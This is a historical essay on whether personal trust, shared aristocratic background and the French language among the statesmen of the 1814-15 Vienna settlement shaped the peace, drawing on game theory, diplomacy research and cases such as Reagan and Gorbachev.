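# Aristocratic diplomacy and personal trust among the statesmen of the Vienna settlement

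## The Vienna settlement, its statesmen and the claim that they trusted one another

The Vienna settlement is the set of treaties of 1814 and 1815 that redrew the map of Europe after Napoleon's defeat. France and its neighbours had been at war almost continuously since 1792. At its largest, Napoleon's empire stretched from northern Portugal to the Russian frontier, and his relatives and marshals held many of the thrones in between. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia did the most to defeat him, and they largely controlled the peacemaking. These four states and France, which they admitted to their circle in 1818, were the great powers of the period.

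A handful of ministers and one emperor conducted the important negotiations. They were noblemen, they dealt with one another in French, and for much of 1814 and 1815 they lived in the same towns and went to the same dinners. Europe then went almost four decades without a war between great powers, and many writers have connected that peace to the personal ties among these men.

### What the powers settled

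The allies made peace with France before the Congress of Vienna met. The First Peace of Paris, signed on 30 May 1814, left France with roughly its borders of 1 January 1792, under a restored Bourbon king, Louis XVIII. Article 32 called a general congress at Vienna to deal with the rest of Europe. A secret article reserved the real decisions to the four allies, and the peoples of Europe, who expected great things of the congress, did not know about it. More than 200 states and princely houses sent delegates. In *The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815*, a handbook he wrote in 1918 for officials facing the next great peace conference, the British historian Charles Webster judged that the outcome would have been much the same if most of these delegates had stayed away.

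Land took up most of the negotiators' time. The changes at issue in Poland and Germany alone affected 32 million people. Under the Final Act of 9 June 1815, Russia took most of the Duchy of Warsaw, the Polish state Napoleon had created. Prussia got part of Saxony and a large block of territory on the Rhine, and Austria got much of northern Italy. The former Austrian Netherlands, roughly modern Belgium, went to the Dutch king as a barrier against France. Thirty-eight German states formed a loose confederation under Austrian presidency.

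Napoleon had meanwhile escaped from exile on Elba and retaken France, and he lost at Waterloo nine days after the signing. The Second Peace of Paris, of 20 November 1815, was therefore harsher than the first. France gave up some frontier districts, owed an indemnity of 700 million francs and had to accept an allied army of 150,000 men in its northern departments for up to five years. Prussia and several smaller German states wanted to dismember France and take territory including Alsace and Lorraine, but the British ministers and the tsar stopped them.

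### The Concert, the Congress System and two alliances

On that same day in November, the four allies signed the treaty that historians call the Quadruple Alliance, which renewed a pact they had made at Chaumont during the war. Most of the treaty concerns France. The signatories agreed to uphold the peace terms and keep the Bonaparte family off the French throne. Article VI also committed the four powers to hold meetings of their sovereigns or ministers at fixed periods, to consult on their common interests and on measures for keeping the peace.

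The Holy Alliance is a different document, though people have confused the two ever since. The monarchs of Russia, Austria and Prussia signed it on 26 September 1815 at the tsar's urging. It bound them only to a vague promise to conduct public affairs on Christian principles. The British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, called it a "piece of sublime mysticism and nonsense". Britain's Prince Regent avoided signing by sending a personal letter that did not commit his ministers.

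The Concert of Europe grew out of the habit of meeting. It was the great powers' practice after 1815 of settling disputes by consultation and not acting alone on matters that concerned them all, and it had no charter or secretariat. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, notes that its congresses and conferences ran on flexible arrangements, whereas the League of Nations and the United Nations later had written rules and permanent bodies. Another encyclopedia entry, *Concert of Europe*, treats Article VI on its own as little more than a pious exhortation and calls the Concert "as much a state of mind as a formal organization".

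In *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Kyle Lascurettes (2017) defines the Concert as an agreement among the leading statesmen of the great powers to follow and enforce certain principles on the European continent. The most important principle was that none of them would change the territorial order without the consent of the others, or at least without consulting them. Because the Concert had so few formal institutions, it depended heavily on the statesmen who ran it.

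The Congress System is a narrower term. It covers the run of great-power meetings from 1818 to 1822, the Concert's most organised phase.

The main dates are these:

- **March 1814:** Treaty of Chaumont. The four allies promise to make no separate peace with France and to stay allied for at least twenty years.
- **30 May 1814:** First Peace of Paris.
- **September 1814 to June 1815:** Congress of Vienna. In January, with the talks deadlocked, Austria, Britain and France sign a secret treaty against Prussia and Russia.
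- **26 September 1815:** Holy Alliance.
- **20 November 1815:** Second Peace of Paris and Quadruple Alliance.
- **Autumn 1818:** Congress of Aix-la-Chapelle (Aachen). The allies end the occupation of France and admit it to the Concert.
- **1820 to 1822:** Congresses of Troppau, Laibach and Verona.
- **1830 to 1839:** The powers negotiate the independence of Belgium.
- **1841:** The Straits Convention sets rules for warships passing through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles.
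- **1848:** Revolution in Vienna drives the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, from office.
- **1853 to 1856:** Crimean War. Britain and France fight Russia on the side of the Ottoman Empire.

### Six men and their masters

A good understanding between two ministers can alter policy only if those ministers make policy, so it matters how free each man was to decide. In Webster's view, the three continental allies were all autocracies in which one man made most of the decisions, though he was not always the foreign minister.

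Tsar Alexander I of Russia (reigned 1801–1825) answered to nobody and acted as his own foreign minister at Vienna. His Russian subjects disliked the march on Paris and his plan for a Polish kingdom under his own crown, but he went ahead with both. He chose his advisers, nearly all of them non-Russian, for the issue at hand.

Karl Nesselrode formally led Alexander's delegation but was, in Webster's words, "a secretary, and not a Minister". Metternich and Castlereagh valued him mostly as a way to get their arguments to the tsar. He became foreign minister in 1816, shared the post with Ioannis Capodistrias until 1822, and then held it alone until 1856, mostly under Alexander's successor, Nicholas I.

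Klemens von Metternich directed Austrian foreign policy from 1809 to 1848 and held the title of chancellor from 1821. He answered to Emperor Francis, whom Webster describes as colourless and occasionally obstinate, and later to Francis's son Ferdinand. Rivals at court worked against him during the congress, but he could generally do as he thought fit.

Viscount Castlereagh, British foreign secretary from 1812 until his suicide in 1822, answered to a cabinet under the prime minister, Lord Liverpool, and also had to consider Parliament. His colleagues knew little about the Continent and cared even less about it, so he had considerable freedom. The memorandum that served as his instructions in December 1813 is in his own handwriting. The cabinet could still overrule him. In 1815 Liverpool struck the words "legitimate sovereign" from Castlereagh's draft of the Quadruple Alliance because he foresaw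 a debate in Parliament on the right of a people to choose its king.

Karl August von Hardenberg, chancellor of Prussia from 1810 until his death in 1822, had less freedom than Metternich. His king, Frederick William III, was devoted to Alexander, and the Prussian generals had their own aims. After Waterloo, Hardenberg admitted to a British diplomat that he felt he was among "Praetorian bands", the guards who installed and deposed Roman emperors.

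Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand, once Napoleon's foreign minister, had helped to depose him and went to Vienna to represent Louis XVIII. He wrote the instructions for his own mission, but the king distrusted him enough to negotiate with Metternich behind his back. Talleyrand served the restored monarchy as foreign minister only from May 1814 to September 1815, when Louis forced him out.

By the end of 1825 four of the six had died or left office. Metternich and Nesselrode remained, and they dealt with each other as foreign ministers for thirty-two years, from 1816 to 1848. If long acquaintance builds trust between statesmen, these two had an unusually good chance to develop it.

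### The claim in four premises

Admirers of the Vienna statesmen tend to run several ideas together. It helps to take them apart:

1. The statesmen shared a class, a language and a network.
2. These ties produced trust, or at least easier understanding.
3. That trust or understanding changed what governments did.
4. People could build something similar today, whether among heads of government, among their officials or among the leaders of companies developing artificial intelligence.

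*The Congress of Vienna, 1814-1815* (Thellier, 2019), a master's thesis by a French army major at the US Marine Corps staff college, offers a modern version that touches all four. Thellier argues that the peace shows "the importance of shared political culture in achieving an outcome acceptable by all parties". The negotiators were aristocrats with cosmopolitan educations who all spoke French, so they could talk directly with little risk of misreading one another. They also understood what geography and history had taught each country to fear, which led the victors to hold back from crushing France. Thellier credits the congress with 55 years of peace among the major powers, but the Crimean War took place during that period.

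Thellier uses "shared political culture" to mean the ability to put oneself in the mind of another actor. This falls short of trust, since a negotiator may understand his opponent perfectly and conclude that the man is lying. Thellier's argument is mainly about understanding, and the second premise includes the words "or at least" to cover arguments like his.

Other writers emphasise different factors. Engelsberg Ideas' *The lost art of statecraft*, an essay by the historian Ioannes Chountis de Fabbri, presents Metternich's system as inseparable from the man who ran it. In his account, "a shared type they could recognise in each other" linked the great diplomats of the century. This type was the cultivated generalist with wide reading and experience outside diplomacy. One of his examples is Benjamin Disraeli, who entered politics without connections and addressed the Congress of Berlin in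 1878 in English, so neither inherited rank nor the French language can explain much of the link. In *What the Concert of Europe Can Teach Us About Preserving Peace*, Robert Skidelsky (2023) locates the bond between countries. He describes the Concert as serving to prevent war among states with shared interests and values, which could be true even if their ministers had loathed one another.

The doubts start at the second premise. Webster found that the allies' "rivalry and suspicion" grew as Napoleon's empire fell apart, and that personal friction made their political quarrels more serious, so close acquaintance can evidently do harm as well as good. By his account, scarcely one of the statesmen expected the peace to last. A minister could also think well of Tsar Alexander and still want allies against him. Thellier's own thesis includes the sharpest statement of this doubt, a line from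 the historian Paul Schroeder on the crisis of that winter: noble as Alexander might be, his personal qualities were "not a sufficient guarantee" that Russia would never misuse its strength.

Realists, the scholars of international relations who explain what states do by their power and national interests, dispute the third premise. According to Lascurettes, they hold that the Concert either never existed or amounted to "high-minded rhetoric that had little tangible effect on state behavior". He thinks the evidence is against them, and that leaders in this period both spoke and acted in ways realist theory would not predict. But he grants that the powers often threatened one another at Concert meetings, though they rarely carried out the threats, and that whatever common outlook they developed hardly reached beyond a small elite.

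On building something similar today, Thellier concedes that the world no longer has an international aristocracy bound by family ties, but he calls the existence of common traits among today's global elites "undeniable". Diplomats from many countries have trained partly in the West, and the internet has spread knowledge of other cultures and made culture more uniform. He admits that the learning runs mostly one way, because Westerners do not usually study in less powerful countries. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, begins by recognising that a modern concert would have to differ from the old one in many ways. Anyone who wants to borrow the model therefore has to say which parts of it were worth having, and whether the personal ties were among them.

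## What personal trust is and how it could produce cooperation

Personal trust is one individual's willingness to risk harm from another because of a belief about that person's character or intentions. For example, a foreign minister might send an army home because his counterpart across the border has promised to do the same. If the promise is false, his country will face an army without having one. The minister trusts his counterpart if he takes this risk because he judges the man honest, but if he takes it because he knows the neighbour's treasury is empty, he is relying on the neighbour's lack of money. The political theorist Russell Hardin similarly distinguished trust from confidence when he said that he did "not trust the sun to rise each day" but was merely very confident that it would, a remark included in the glossary of InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records.

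Class solidarity is the readiness to favour or spare others of one's own class, whatever state they serve. It does not require believing that they are honest, so a count may go easy on a defeated duke he considers a liar. In practice, solidarity and belief in others' honesty are hard to separate because, according to Hardin (2004), people in a very small, close society can expect punishment if they exploit the rest, so moral commitment and self-interest push everyone towards the same behaviour. A nobleman who kept his word to other noblemen may have acted from honour, fear of exclusion, or both.

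Easy communication can make a promise clear without making it believable. Reliance on shared interest comes closer to trust, and Hardin thought that much of what people call trust is a version of it. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he called this "encapsulated interest": I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a reason of your own to take my interests into account. Henry Farrell, in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, discusses the philosopher Lawrence Becker's objection that this is not trust at all, only knowledge about other people or power over them. Farrell considers that a large oversimplification. If Hardin is right about a pair of statesmen, their trust should fade once one of them no longer needs the other, whereas trust in a man's character should outlast the need for him. Historians can therefore best distinguish the two when the statesmen's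 interests diverge.

Some people are also more trusting than others. Brian Rathbun's *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012) applied Eric Uslaner's distinction between generalised and particularised trust to the study of foreign policy. Nicholas Wheeler explains the distinction in Jervis, Stein and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-4*, a scholarly exchange about his own work. Particularised trustors trust only people within a narrow moral community, while generalised trustors accept that people outside it may be trustworthy too. A diplomat who trusted only gentlemen would be a particularised trustor. A diplomat has either disposition before he meets his counterpart, so it cannot be a judgement of that counterpart.

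### A worked example

The effect of trust depends on what each side would gain by cheating. Two states each choose between restraint and arming without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to one state, and the other faces the same numbers.

| | The other restrains itself | The other arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Arming** | 3 or 6 | 2 |

Suppose that arming against a restrained neighbour is worth 3 to a state, and let *p* be the probability that the neighbour will restrain itself. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is more than 2/3.

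This is an assurance problem, in which each side prefers to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to. A minister should arm if he thinks the other side is 60 per cent likely to show restraint, but not if he thinks it is 70 per cent likely. A friendly dinner might raise his estimate by that much, so trust can decide the outcome even though nobody's interests have changed.

Now suppose that arming against a restrained neighbour is worth 6. The expected value of arming is then 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 4*p*, which is 2 more than the 4*p* expected from restraint, whatever *p* is. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Believing in the other man's honesty does not help, because a minister who is certain of it still does better by arming against him.

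Solidarity could still work where trust fails, because it changes what people want. Suppose each minister gives the other's payoff 0.6 times the weight of his own. Against a restrained neighbour, restraint is now worth 4 + 2.4 = 6.4 to him, and arming is worth 6. Against an armed neighbour, restraint is worth 3.6 and arming 3.2. He should choose restraint, then, whatever he expects his neighbour to do. Any weight above one half has this effect, but that is a lot to expect of a foreign minister.

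Cooperation is easier to sustain when the choice is repeated. Suppose the states face it every year, and each restrains itself until the other arms, after which both arm permanently. A state that cheats gains 2 in that year, by getting 6 instead of 4, and loses 2 in every later year. If a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff today, where δ is the discount factor, the later losses add up to 2δ/(1 − δ). They match or exceed the gain when δ is at least 1/2.

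Even then, restraint is not guaranteed. If both states arm every year, neither gains by stopping alone, so mutual suspicion can also last. Suppose each minister must choose at the start between always arming and restraining himself until the other arms. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is the better choice if he believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other has chosen it too. With a factor of 0.5, he would do no better by choosing restraint than by always arming, even if he were certain the other had chosen restraint.

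An understanding can also end without any cheating, through a death, a dismissal or a lost election. If it survives each round with probability *s*, and both states arm permanently once it ends, they weight the next round by δ*s* instead of δ. Cooperation then requires δ*s* to be at least 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.9, *s* must be at least 5/9.

That limit allows for a lot of turnover, since an understanding at the limit would last only 2.25 rounds on average. A greater temptation leaves less room for turnover. If arming against a restrained neighbour yielded 10, *s* would have to be at least 5/6. Fragile understandings also take more trust to start. With a one-in-five chance of collapse each round, the one-in-nine threshold rises to about 39 per cent. Castlereagh's suicide in 1822 was a break of this sort, and what survived of his understandings depended on his successor.

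### Wheeler and Holmes on meeting in person

The example takes the probability *p* as given. Wheeler and his fellow political scientist Marcus Holmes try to explain how a leader could estimate it soundly, and both put great weight on meeting in person. They are arguing against a common view among theorists, described by Holmes (2013) in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, that personal diplomacy is "cheap talk" because leaders have reasons to deceive.

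Wheeler's *Trusting Enemies* (2018) contrasts calculative trust with bonded trust. A leader with calculative trust has weighed the risk and accepted it, while one with bonded trust no longer weighs it, at least when it comes to the other person's intent and integrity.

Before two enemies can get that far, each needs what Wheeler calls security dilemma sensibility, the capacity to see that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own behaviour may have caused it. When they meet, each looks for an "index of trustworthiness", meaning signs that seem to prove good faith by themselves. If all goes well, they come to see each other as human beings, identify with each other's interests and value each other's security for its own sake. In terms of the worked example, Wheeler's leaders first revise their estimate of *p* and then their payoffs.

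Wheeler also claims that leaders cannot read an enemy's peace signals accurately until the two sides' leaders have formed bonded trust. His example is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, who flew to Jerusalem in 1977 and recognised Israel in a speech to its parliament. Sadat took about as great a political risk as an Arab leader could, yet Wheeler holds that the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, did not take the visit as proof of peaceful intent. Janice Stein, one of the reviewers in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, answers that most of Israel's other senior leaders did read Sadat correctly. Sadat and Begin disliked each other intensely, but after hard bargaining and with much American help their governments reached a treaty that has lasted. Stein's account of how enemies make durable agreements seems stronger than Wheeler's.

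Only one of the three cases in *Trusting Enemies*, the American-Soviet one, ends in both bonded trust and an agreement. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, connected over a private lunch in September 1998 after failing to do so at two formal meetings. Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, destroyed the resulting peace process by attacking India at Kargil. Sharif may have been sincere, but he could not make the army comply. Anyone who relied on a minister whom a cabinet or a king could overrule faced the same danger. Keren Yarhi-Milo, the other reviewer, points out that Wheeler has no theory of how trust spreads from two leaders to their governments, and Wheeler accepts that the problem is unsolved.

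Holmes (2018), in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, draws on neuroscience to dispute the assumption that nobody can know another person's intentions. In an interview with his university, William & Mary, he said that people have "fairly refined access to the minds of other people", and he pointed to the brain's mirroring system. Mirror neurons fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. fp21's *Does UNGA Matter?*, a research review, describes a scanning experiment in which partners' brain activity synchronized when they talked face to face but not when they could only hear each other.

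Synchrony doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and later work has weakened the link between mirror neurons and understanding intentions. In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions*, Thompson, Bird and Catmur (2022) showed people pictures of hands with a phrase for the movement ("to turn") or its purpose ("to open"), and asked whether phrase and picture matched. When magnetic pulses disrupted a mirror-neuron region in 36 participants, any trouble they had identifying purposes depended on their trouble identifying movements. Brain scans during the same task found a separate response to purposes in areas that people use to reason about other minds, but not in the mirror regions. So a diplomat may still work out his counterpart's intentions, but he does so by inference and can get them wrong.

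Not all meetings produce goodwill. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) propose four conditions for a positive bond: the leaders are physically together, they keep outsiders away, they attend to the same thing and they share a mood. Their example of failure is the Vienna summit of 1961, after which John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had "just beat the hell out of me". Holmes and Wheeler think Khrushchev's dominance there helped persuade him to put missiles in Cuba.

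### How well leaders judge sincerity

Yarhi-Milo agrees that personal impressions matter, but her research shows why that can be worrying. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine what British officials in the 1930s, and American officials under Carter and Reagan, treated as evidence of an enemy's intentions. Intelligence agencies mostly watched military strength. Political leaders gave great weight to vivid information, above all their own impressions from meetings, and sometimes ignored actions that had required great sacrifices from the other side.

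She chooses not to say whether the leaders judged correctly, since that would require knowing what their adversaries really intended. There is little doubt, however, that Neville Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. In September 1938, after the first of their three meetings, the British prime minister wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon", and he told the Cabinet that Hitler would keep his word to him. Some colleagues thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than Chamberlain's impression of him. German troops marched into Prague within six months.

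Laboratory experiments on detecting lies suggest that Chamberlain was not unusually gullible. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether statements were true or false. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies.

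In the worked example, a minister who began 60 per cent sure of his counterpart and then formed a favourable impression of this quality over dinner should move to about 63 per cent. That is still below two-thirds, so the impression should not have changed his mind. But these judges were mostly assessing strangers. Statesmen who dealt with one another for months also had a record of kept and broken promises, which is much better evidence than demeanour. fp21 also mentions specialists in deception who think that emotional mirroring may help people tell honest from dishonest intentions.

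### Experiments on talk and cooperation

Face-to-face contact has much stronger support in research on cooperation. The usual experiment presents volunteers with a social dilemma, in which each person does best by exploiting the others but everyone does badly if they all try it. The worked example is a social dilemma when cheating yields 6. Experimenters let some participants talk, prevent others from communicating, and compare how often each group cooperates.

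*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet 2010) combined 45 effect sizes from this literature. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who could communicate was more cooperative than about 84 per cent of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. It was stronger in larger groups and did not differ significantly between talk before a series of rounds and talk during it.

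These are large numbers. In *Reward, punishment, and cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 effect sizes, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different experiments. But *Institutions and cooperation*, a much larger review of six decades of research, also found that communication, rewards and punishments were the strongest influences on cooperation, and that people cooperated more when their interests conflicted less.

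Talk could increase cooperation by making people feel closer, by helping them recognise a cooperative partner, or by letting them make promises they then dislike breaking. He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate these explanations in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points, and they attributed roughly 74 per cent of the increase to recognising the partner's type. In the published version, promises are an important factor but do not account for the largest part of the effect.

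These results are hard to reconcile with the research on lying, perhaps partly because the tasks differ. Noticing that a fellow volunteer is generally cooperative is probably easier than catching a particular lie, and diplomacy is more like catching a lie. Unlike a volunteer, who decides for himself and has had no training in concealment, an ambassador has often had years of it and speaks for a government that may have kept its real plans from him. The experiments make it hard to dismiss talk as useless, but they don't justify assuming an effect of 1.21 at a peace congress.

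### Reagan and Gorbachev

Statesmen can develop personal trust without sharing an upper-class background, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did. Reagan was a shoe salesman's son from Illinois who became a film actor. Gorbachev came from a peasant family in southern Russia and rose through the Communist Party. They talked through interpreters. Yet when asked near the end of his presidency whether Gorbachev was a real friend, Reagan replied that he could not help but say yes.

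Soviet actions account for much of what admirers of the friendship between Reagan and Gorbachev credit to personal chemistry. Holmes and Wheeler say the bond between the two men ensured the Cold War's quiet end, but the chronology in Yarhi-Milo's article supports a more modest claim. In December 1985, a month after the first of their four summits, Reagan still thought Gorbachev was committed to traditional Soviet goals. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, began to reconsider in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted the American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. In 1988, the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plan for competitive elections and an independent judiciary persuaded them.

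But other American officials saw the same deeds and drew different conclusions. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never accepted that Soviet aims had changed, and the intelligence agencies did not revise their estimates until mid-1989. Weinberger had spent much less time with the Soviet leaders, which fits the idea that personal contact helped Reagan and Shultz take the evidence seriously. But he had also been more hostile to begin with, which may also explain why he drew a different conclusion.

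The clearest example of trust is a smaller one. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year. Shultz believed him, though Gorbachev did not announce the withdrawal publicly until five months later.

Reagan still insisted on inspection. When he and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987, Reagan repeated a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev teased him for saying it at every meeting. The treaty abolished a class of missiles and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, some at short notice, and permanently monitor the gates of a missile plant.

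The worked example suggests that the two men may have trusted each other even though they relied on inspection, which some would take as a sign of distrust. An inspector who finds hidden missiles early reduces what a cheat can gain from them. If inspection cuts that gain from 6 to 3, it turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem, and a president who is more than two-thirds sure of his counterpart then has reason to act on that trust.

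## Shared class, the French language and the gentleman's word

Seventeen plenipotentiaries signed the Final Act at Vienna on 9 June 1815. In the English text in "The World and Japan" Database, fifteen sign as princes, dukes, counts, barons or British peers, and the other two were Portuguese. On rank alone, the men who made the settlement belonged to one class, but a title is weak evidence of a common background. The father of Prince Razumovsky, who signed for Russia, had herded cattle in a Cossack village until his own elder brother became the favourite of the Empress Elizabeth. The Duke of Dalberg, who signed for France, was a German from Mainz.

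### Where the negotiators came from

The table covers the five leading ministers and four of the foreigners who advised Tsar Alexander.

| | Born | Family | Served in 1814–15 | Earlier service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Metternich** | Koblenz, 1773 | Rhineland counts | Austria | None |
| **Hardenberg** | Essenrode, 1750 | Hanoverian nobility | Prussia | Hanover, Brunswick |
| **Nesselrode** | Lisbon, 1780 | German counts | Russia | None |
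| **Talleyrand** | Paris, 1754 | Old French nobility | Louis XVIII | The Church, the Revolution, Napoleon |
| **Castlereagh** | Dublin, 1769 | Ulster landowners, peers since 1789 | Britain | The Irish administration |
| **Capodistrias** | Corfu, 1776 | Ionian nobility | Russia | The Ionian republic |
| **Pozzo di Borgo** | Corsica, 1764 | Minor Corsican nobility | Russia | The French assembly, British-ruled Corsica |
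| **Stein** | Nassau, 1757 | Imperial knights | Alexander, as adviser | Prussia |
| **Czartoryski** | Warsaw, 1770 | Polish princes | Alexander, as adviser | Russia, as foreign minister |

Only Talleyrand and Castlereagh served the country of their birth, and Castlereagh was born in Ireland, which was a separate kingdom until he helped push through its union with Britain.

Metternich's family had ties to the Habsburgs before he moved to Vienna. His native Koblenz belonged to the archbishop of Trier, a prince of the Holy Roman Empire, whose emperor was a Habsburg. Metternich's father, a diplomat, had already left the archbishop's service for the emperor's. The son studied at Strasbourg and Mainz and spoke French better than German. In 1794 a French army seized all the family's estates except one in Bohemia, and he joined his parents in Vienna, almost a refugee. A year later he married a granddaughter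 of Kaunitz, the former Austrian chancellor, and the marriage opened Viennese society to him. In 1817, after the congress, his sister extended the family's connections by marrying a duke of Württemberg who was Tsar Alexander's uncle and Emperor Francis's brother-in-law.

The statesmen's social world was small, and knowing people well could mean knowing something discreditable about them. Hardenberg began as an official in Hanover, which George III of Britain also ruled. He hoped to become its envoy in London, but around 1781 his wife had an affair there with the Prince of Wales, and the scandal forced him out of Hanoverian service. He then worked for the Duke of Brunswick and entered Prussian service about ten years later. By 1814 the Prince was Britain's Prince Regent, and Hardenberg was negotiating with his ministers.

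Nesselrode comes closest to the pure type of cosmopolitan aristocrat. His father, a count of the Holy Roman Empire, was Catherine the Great's ambassador to Portugal. His mother was a Protestant, so he was baptised in the chapel of the British embassy and counted as a member of the Church of England. He went to school in Berlin, and he ran Russian foreign policy for decades although he reputedly could not write Russian and spoke it badly. His marriage to the daughter of the Russian finance minister did more than his birth to establish him in St Petersburg.

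Talleyrand had the oldest name of the five ministers and the least conventional career. His family put him into the Church because of a damaged foot. As a bishop he proposed that the revolutionary state take the Church's property, and he then served the Directory and Napoleon. His wife, who was born in India, had no standing at the old courts, but his nephew's marriage gave him a family connection in the society where he had to work in 1814. Thellier notes that the nephew married a younger sister of the Duchess of Sagan, one of the hostesses of Vienna, and that the tsar approved the match in return for Talleyrand's help against Napoleon.

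### Castlereagh, the exception

Castlereagh fits badly into the picture of a shared aristocratic background. His grandfather bought the family's Ulster estates with money that came largely from his wife's brother, a governor of Bombay. His father spent about £60,000 to get him elected to the Irish parliament in 1790, a sum that many continental princes could not have raised. He went to school in Armagh and spent a short time at Cambridge, and a tour in his early twenties was about all he saw of the Continent before he joined the allied ministers in January 1814. Thellier is therefore wrong to say that he had an aristocratic education that took him across Europe.

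Castlereagh had also learned his trade in a different setting from his counterparts. He led the House of Commons as well as the Foreign Office, while none of them had to win votes in an elected chamber. Liverpool called him home from Vienna in February 1815, four months before the Final Act, because the government needed him in the Commons. Unlike Metternich, he also spoke for a party, and a nineteenth-century collection of portraits of European diplomats, available from Project Gutenberg, praises him as "the faithful interpreter of the views of the Tory party".

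It is unclear how well Castlereagh spoke French, though he knew enough to get through months of conferences. Thellier contrasts the elegance of Metternich and Talleyrand with a Castlereagh who was "cumbersome in expression", but people complained of his English too. In the dedication of *Don Juan*, written in 1818, Byron called him an orator "of such set trash of phrase" that even his flatterers dared not praise him. A man who was ponderous in his own language would have been ponderous in any other, so Thellier's remark doesn't establish how good his French was. Fluency seems to have mattered less than the argument from shared language implies, since Castlereagh had as much influence on the settlement as anyone except Metternich and the tsar.

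Castlereagh and Metternich grew up in very different societies but got on well almost from their first meeting, which is evidence against the idea that cooperation at Vienna required a common upbringing.

### The tsar's foreigners

Alexander's advisers seem to be the best evidence of an aristocracy that crossed national borders. The Russian emperor, whose own tutor had been Swiss, took advice from a Corfiot who had studied medicine at Padua, a Corsican lawyer, a German knight and a Polish prince. If loyalty to a nation meant little to such people, one might expect them to treat Europe's quarrels with some detachment.

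Tsar Alexander I's foreign advisers had attached themselves to him partly because Russia could do for their countries what they could not do themselves. Czartoryski had come to St Petersburg in 1795 as a virtual hostage, after the last partition of Poland, and he used his influence to try to restore a Polish kingdom. Stein, a German patriot whom Napoleon had outlawed, wanted a stronger Germany. Pozzo di Borgo had been a friend of the young Bonaparte and then his enemy in Corsican politics, and he pursued the feud from one employer to the next. Capodistrias hoped for a free Greece and eventually became its first head of state. The advisers also disagreed sharply with one another. Stein and Pozzo both advised Alexander against the Polish plan that Czartoryski favoured.

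Service abroad shows that a court would hire a foreign nobleman and that he would find its manners familiar, but it is poor evidence that he had stopped caring about where he came from.

### What the congress did for other noblemen

The congress did little for nobles who had no army behind them, which suggests that class solidarity had limits. During Napoleon's reorganisation of Germany, larger states had absorbed dozens of small principalities, and their dispossessed rulers, known as the mediatised princes, petitioned to get them back. Almost none succeeded. In Article 59 of the Final Act, which the French society Amis de Talleyrand publishes in the original, the powers left the new German Diet to consider whether the mediatised states should have a few collective votes. The families did get a guarantee of equal rank with the ruling houses, which mattered when they arranged marriages. Metternich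 came from one of these families, but he followed Austria's interest, which lay in good relations with the states that had absorbed them.

The patricians of the Venetian and Genoese republics were among the oldest ruling elites in Europe, but the congress gave Venice to Austria and Genoa to the king of Sardinia.

Relatives of reigning monarchs did much better. Under the Final Act, Napoleon's wife Marie Louise, the Austrian emperor's daughter, received the duchy of Parma. The Spanish infanta Maria Luisa received Lucca and an annuity of 500,000 francs, which the Austrian emperor and the grand duke of Tuscany promised to pay until a better establishment could be found for her. This looks like solidarity, though more among dynasties than among noblemen in general. Even here, solidarity is hard to separate from interest, since having Habsburgs in both Parma and Tuscany suited Austria very well.

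### French as a working language

The negotiators used French, the language of the country they had just defeated, an irony Baigorri-Jalon points out in *Two centuries of diplomatic interpreting from top hat to short sleeves diplomacy*. It was the usual language of diplomacy, and several of them spoke it at home. Ministers could talk without an interpreter in the room, which made confidential conversation much easier. They could also work on a single text, which avoided the risk that each side would later appeal to whichever of two authentic versions suited it. Diplomats also had a stock of French terms with settled meanings. A reviewer in The Spectator (1917), discussing Ernest Satow's manual of diplomatic practice, thought these terms so convenient that French was "not now likely to be superseded", but the peace treaty with Germany two years later had equally authentic texts in French and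 English.

Talleyrand's first weeks in Vienna show how a common language could help a diplomat argue his case and make a disagreement clearer without reducing it. At a meeting with the ministers of the four powers that had beaten Napoleon, someone mentioned "the allied powers". According to the account that Thellier repeats, Talleyrand asked whom they were allied against, since Napoleon was on Elba, France had made peace, and the king of France was surely not the enemy. If there were still allies, he said, he had no business being in the room. A few days later he demanded that a public declaration promise proceedings in conformity with public law. Hardenberg objected loudly that this went without saying. Talleyrand answered that it would go even better if they said it, and he got his phrase. Both stories come from Talleyrand, whose accounts usually favour him, but nobody in them misunderstands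 anyone. The Prussians opposed the words "public law" because they understood exactly what these would do to their claim on Saxony.

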